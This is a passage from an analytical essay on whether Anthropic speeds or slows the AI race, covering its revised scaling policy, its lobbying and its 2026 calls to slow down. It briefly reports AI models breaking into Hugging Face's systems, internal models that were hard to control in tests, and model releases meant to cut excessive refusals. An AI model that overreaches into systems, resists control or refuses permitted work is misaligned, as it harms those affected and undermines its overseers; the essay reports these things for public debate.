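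Karnofsky also thinks that rigid commitments distorted Anthropic's priorities. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and people took the policy to require defences against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without a pause or near-pause that might last years, and he thought Anthropic would be wrong to slow down that much alone.

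In his experience, a target worked best when it was ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took sustained work from many departments. But he found no clear point at which the danger began. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

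These are good reasons to want a different policy, but they do not show that Anthropic had reserved this flexibility in the old one. Mowshowitz quotes the escape clause from version 2, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as meaning that Anthropic is willing to cross such a threshold first.

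Aysja Johnson, a LessWrong writer, objected to Karnofsky's description of the change as the natural development of a living document. She wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the conditional commitments altogether. She said this broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on, including when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

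Habryka heard a dozen or more assurances, most of them while asking employees about the earlier promise not to push the frontier. In almost every conversation, they told him that whatever anyone had vaguely said about the frontier, the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. Some also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent. Yudkowsky had never relied on such assurances.

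Thomas, who prefers the new policy, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic was therefore still publishing its "public commitment" four months after colleagues had begun to discuss replacing it, though Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication. Even so, outsiders who relied on the commitment in 2025 knew less than staff did about whether it would last.

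Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it was breaking its promises, but that good reasons for breaking them do not undo the harm. He now wants Anthropic to say it "intends" to do things and to stop using the word "committed". Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable, so he and Karnofsky disagree less about the rewrite than about what Anthropic owes people who believed the original. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, which researches AI governance, likewise preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not follow.

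On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. No published rule obviously required the delay. However, it is much less than the halt to scaling described in 2023, and it has not yet shown whether Anthropic would accept serious commercial harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news.

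### Lobbying on state and federal law

Critics also compare Anthropic's public calls for regulation with its conduct once legislators wrote a bill. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate hearing that the law should require testing and auditing during training and should make every model meet set standards before release. A year later, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety protocols. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose precautions fell short, even before any harm occurred.

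Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In its letter, the company asked them to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" and to drop most enforcement before a catastrophe occurred. It also opposed creating a state agency with power to set safety standards. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own RSP when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Karnofsky's later account of the RSP suggests that this argument was sincere. But the argument is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had told the Senate, and it suited a company that wanted fewer constraints.

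By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of the requests, partly met three and rejected one. Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it was not certain. It did not formally endorse the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Samin points out that Anthropic stated its position in the subject line of the first letter, as is customary in Sacramento, but did not declare support in the subject line of the second.

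Samin goes further and says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and behaved better than its rivals only because its staff pushed back. An Anthropic employee replied that both claims were false, but said it was "complicated" whether the company had watered the bill down, because it had been trying to get a weaker bill that could pass in place of a strong one that could not. The letters show that Anthropic sought a weaker bill and ended up cautiously in favour of it. Samin bases his claims about hidden motives largely on sources he does not name.

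In 2025, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who speaks for the company on policy, wrote that New York's RAISE Act appeared to allow multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the bill, answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark may have meant companies that are small only compared with Google, but most readers would have thought of start-ups, and the claim was wrong about them. Samin calls the claim a lie, inferring from Clark's job that he knew it was false.

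He also reports that Clark pressed Congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to have federal law override state AI laws. One commenter said that nobody could evaluate this without knowing what Obernolte already planned and exactly what Clark asked for.

Since then, Anthropic's record has become more mixed. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and supported an amended RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But in October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would have overridden some state laws and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not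 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Six weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In the same essay, he wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passages on state law and liability and strongly agrees with them.

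Samin had argued a year earlier that whenever Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, they moved towards a less responsible position. Their public statements on regulation no longer fit that pattern. It is too early to tell whether their lobbying will match those statements, and the leaked bill is a reason to check.

### Broken promises and the speed of the race

Anyone who tolerated Anthropic because they thought it would stay behind the frontier, or stop at a fixed line, got less restraint than they expected. That matters to the charge that Anthropic fuels the race, because the promised restraint was supposed to prevent this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of the critics' reasoning. He believes a leading company can do more to influence its rivals to adopt better practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

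He does not say by how much, and the amount can't be worked out from the broken promises. If Anthropic had withheld Claude 3 Opus until a competitor matched it, customers would have waited longer for a better model, but OpenAI and Google might have worked just as fast. A company that had promised nothing could have released the same model with the same effect on its rivals. To show that the promises themselves sped up the race, critics would need to find engineers, investors or officials who helped Anthropic, or left it alone, because they believed the promises. Thomas's admission about recruiting is some evidence of this, but it includes no numbers.

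Mowshowitz argues that by breaking a promise, the rewrite also made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments, and any agreement to slow down together would depend on that trust.

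## Would the race be slower without Anthropic?

Some people who want AI development to slow down still think the world is better off with Anthropic in the race. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read rationalist blogger, made this case in a 2026 reply to Bensinger on X. If MIRI had got its way, he wrote, nobody would have founded Anthropic and no safety-minded people would have joined AI companies. The race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, whose alignment teams would do little beyond stopping models from saying bad words. In exchange, the world would have gained "a couple more years", which Alexander thought would have been pointless.

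Alexander later placed Dario Amodei somewhere between a friend, an ally of convenience and a negotiating partner, and said Amodei might become an enemy if safety advocates alienated him. Even so, he said that having someone like that run a leading AI company was better than he had expected.

Shlegeris generally favours pausing AI, yet he said in a comment that it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier. He gave no argument for this in that comment. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter with a similar view said it typically rests on the belief that moderately more effort on ordinary safety measures would substantially reduce the risk. If so, a company could make up for its contribution to the race by putting more effort into these measures than its rivals do. A critic in the thread rejected the premise, arguing that only a superhuman AI system could solve the alignment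 problem for its developers, and that such a system would kill them instead.

Karnofsky, who has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage, gave Wiblin a more detailed defence in July 2025. He described three ways a frontier company can reduce the risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on competitors by attracting staff who want to work somewhere responsible, and use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do.

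His model for this was an Open Philanthropy-funded campaign to get food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he thought perhaps half or more had kept their pledges. He said people who work this way have to accept that they are making a bad situation better without making it good, and that only government policy can reduce the risk to a low level. The comparison helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because the campaigners pressured food companies from outside the industry, while Anthropic develops AI itself.

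### Who would have done the work instead

Alexander's comparison removes both Anthropic and the safety-minded people at every other AI company. If Anthropic alone had never existed, many of its researchers would probably have worked at OpenAI or at Google DeepMind, which Alexander leaves out of his imagined race. Both companies had safety teams, and most of the people on Barnes's list came from them. Carlsmith also feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but adds in a footnote that it is important to imagine what all its current staff would be doing instead.

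Tallinn's argument that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere also leaves open whether another company would have taken Anthropic's place if the founders had stayed at OpenAI.

Customers can sometimes replace a supplier quickly, but researchers who can train a frontier model are much harder to replace. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours after the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

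Bensinger is usually somewhat sceptical when people blame someone for worsening the race, since somebody else might have done the same. He thinks this excuse is weaker for effective altruists because their traits and views are so unusual, and that the scientists who might have taken their place would have been more inclined to state their fears plainly and less inclined to play political games. His argument is more about how effective altruists talk about AI than how fast they build it. Shlegeris thought it badly misrepresented Open Philanthropy's staff, and Bensinger apologised for blurring Amodei's current views with broader habits in the movement.

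Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race depends heavily on whether rivals replace the people it hires. Suppose Anthropic recruits 1,000 people (an invented number) for frontier work, and some of them would otherwise have done similar work at rival companies. Those companies might leave the vacancies empty, or they might fill some with people who would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

| Recruits who would have done frontier work elsewhere | People added to the race if rivals fill no vacancies | People added if rivals fill half the vacancies with newcomers |
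|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 550 |
| 50% | 500 | 750 |
| 20% | 800 | 900 |

If researchers are easy to replace, one person's refusal to join Anthropic does little to slow the company down. But OpenAI and Google can then also replace the people they lose to Anthropic, so more people end up in the race. Anthropic may have added almost nobody, though, if investors would otherwise have paid for the same number of jobs at other companies.

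Nobody has measured these shares for Anthropic. Barnes's list suggests a high share for experienced safety researchers, while Samin's claim that dozens of capabilities staff would refuse the same work elsewhere suggests a lower share for at least some engineers. Defenders also disagree about the total effect. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, the result would be "a slight slowing down", while Alexander concedes a larger effect of a couple of years.

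The calculation also treats all recruits as equal, although the people who led the training of GPT-3 surely mattered more than an average engineer. It doesn't count what independent safety groups lose when their staff move to Anthropic, which matters if Habryka is right that the company employs over half of EA's safety talent. It also leaves out the effect of a strong new competitor on how hard OpenAI and Google work. Even separating safety staff from capabilities staff is difficult. One commenter pointed out that many alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT.

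Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### The charge that MIRI sped up AI

Alexander also accused MIRI itself of speeding up AI. He called it "directly responsible" for the current problems because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, replied that this was a myth that spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at promoting stories that help him. Bensinger did not think MIRI had sped up AI on balance. If it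 had, he thought the effect was small and came despite MIRI's extreme caution about saying anything that might hasten AI.

Shlegeris thought Alexander's charge was quite unfair. Even if MIRI did make those introductions, they sped up AI only if DeepMind would have struggled to find money elsewhere. Anyone who accepts Tallinn's defence of his investment in Anthropic should consider the same defence for MIRI.

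Alexander had also accused MIRI and some campaigners for a pause of trying to sabotage every other safety strategy so that people would have to adopt theirs. After Shlegeris objected, Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, apologised, and explained that he had mistaken posts by its staff for the organisation's position. He still objected to the conduct of some individuals, including Bensinger, and did not withdraw his claim that the world would be worse off without Anthropic.

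### What a few more years would be worth

Alexander thinks the extra years would have been pointless because he measures time by how far society has recognized the danger before it arrives. If AI had developed more slowly, he expects people would have recognized the danger later too.

Some events of 2026 support him. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of AI's power and risks became undeniable only in the previous few months. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws in software alarmed governments and companies. He thinks policymakers are now unusually open to acting. If people respond mainly to what models can already do, slower progress would have left them unconcerned for longer.

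But people also start to take the danger seriously because someone explains it to them. Habryka argued that the 200 or more worried people who went to Anthropic, or tried to work from within OpenAI, could have drafted treaties, prepared material for Congress and made the case to the public. He said the political machinery for the lengthy halt that MIRI wants would take a long time to build. A commenter who briefs European policymakers thought the main shortage was of people doing such work. The commenter roughly estimated that 2% of the policymakers they deal with knew enough about the danger to have an opinion, and that about 88% had never had a conversation about it.

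Critics add that Anthropic's reassuring tone delays the awakening to AI's dangers that Alexander is counting on. Bensinger complained about a lack of candour, and Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of narrowing the possible responses to AI and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Alexander replied that Amodei and Karnofsky had both repeatedly called the danger serious. He thought Amodei was trying not to sound like MIRI in order to reach people MIRI had put off. Shlegeris doubted this, because most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI.

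Alexander's argument has a problem. He counts Amodei's appeals to policymakers among Anthropic's benefits, so he must think that what people say can change how soon society wakes up. If so, a few more years of campaigning could have been useful, and misplaced reassurance from a trusted company could do harm.

Time also allows for more safety research. Karnofsky thinks this work used to be frustrating but that researchers now have many concrete projects with measurable results, partly because they have capable models to study. That suggests a year of delay now is more valuable than a year of delay in 2015. Anthropic reports in the same 2026 paper on AI building itself that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double about six times in a couple of years. One critic on LessWrong, asked whether the world would be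 better without Anthropic, said the company probably improves the short term "while also making the short-term shorter (which is way worse)".

### What rivals and lawmakers adopted

The best evidence for a race to the top is that other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have helped, but METR and the British government were also encouraging companies to write such policies.

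Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the California and New York laws on safety frameworks, and a similar one in Illinois. These laws apply to rivals that might never have acted voluntarily, and a legal duty is harder for a company to drop than its own policy. But a duty to follow a published framework demands little if the framework is weak.

In June 2026, Amodei called for stronger rules, modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could block a model that failed. He said Anthropic had supported only transparency laws at first because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He also worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology, a delay that weakens the case for having waited.

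No rival joined Anthropic in a firm commitment to pause, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. Rivals have been more willing to copy less demanding steps. When Amodei announced a commitment on independent evaluators in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Alarming events seem to have prompted OpenAI's boldest safety steps in 2026 more than Anthropic's example did. In July, after AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*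 (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

Some critics doubt that even widely copied safety measures reduce the danger. A LessWrong commenter argued that solving the problems companies and politicians can see may remove their reasons to hold back a model with less visible faults. Another replied that companies seldom hold models back for visible problems, so fixing them is better than hoping they cause a pause.

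### Anthropic's calls to slow down

If Anthropic's place at the front is useful, the company should be able to use it to slow the race when the danger grows. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. It warned that verification would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Pausing alone would change "who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause.

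More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, then asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief noted the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop on its own.

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed on the need for a slower pace.

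Their statements complicate Karnofsky's defence. He had told Wiblin that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted at their better chance of winning. He accepted that racing would be wrong if everyone wanted to go slowly and only feared being overtaken, but he emphatically denied that this was the case. If the other leaders mean what they said in September, it is closer to the truth than he thought. However, agreeing on social media requires little of them, and Musk's company was increasing its spending on AI at the time.

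Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver before companies coordinated their pace, since US law restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The Trump administration called the industry's request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The legal risk justifies caution about joint agreements, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from slowing down alone.

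Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos at the start of September, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says Anthropic designed them to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusing too many requests.

Anthropic has also held some models back, but that doesn't necessarily slow its research. In August, it described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using the model heavily for coding and producing data.

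By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some staff thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees who knew what releasing the models would involve feared that executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

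In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step".

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the offer was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. He supposed that superintelligence might be six generations of Claude away once AI systems begin to improve themselves. The waiting periods would then add up to at most 84 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic could continue its research with older models.

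Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was more welcoming, but thought Amodei's essay did not go far enough. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop and how governments could slow it down. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. In the essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.
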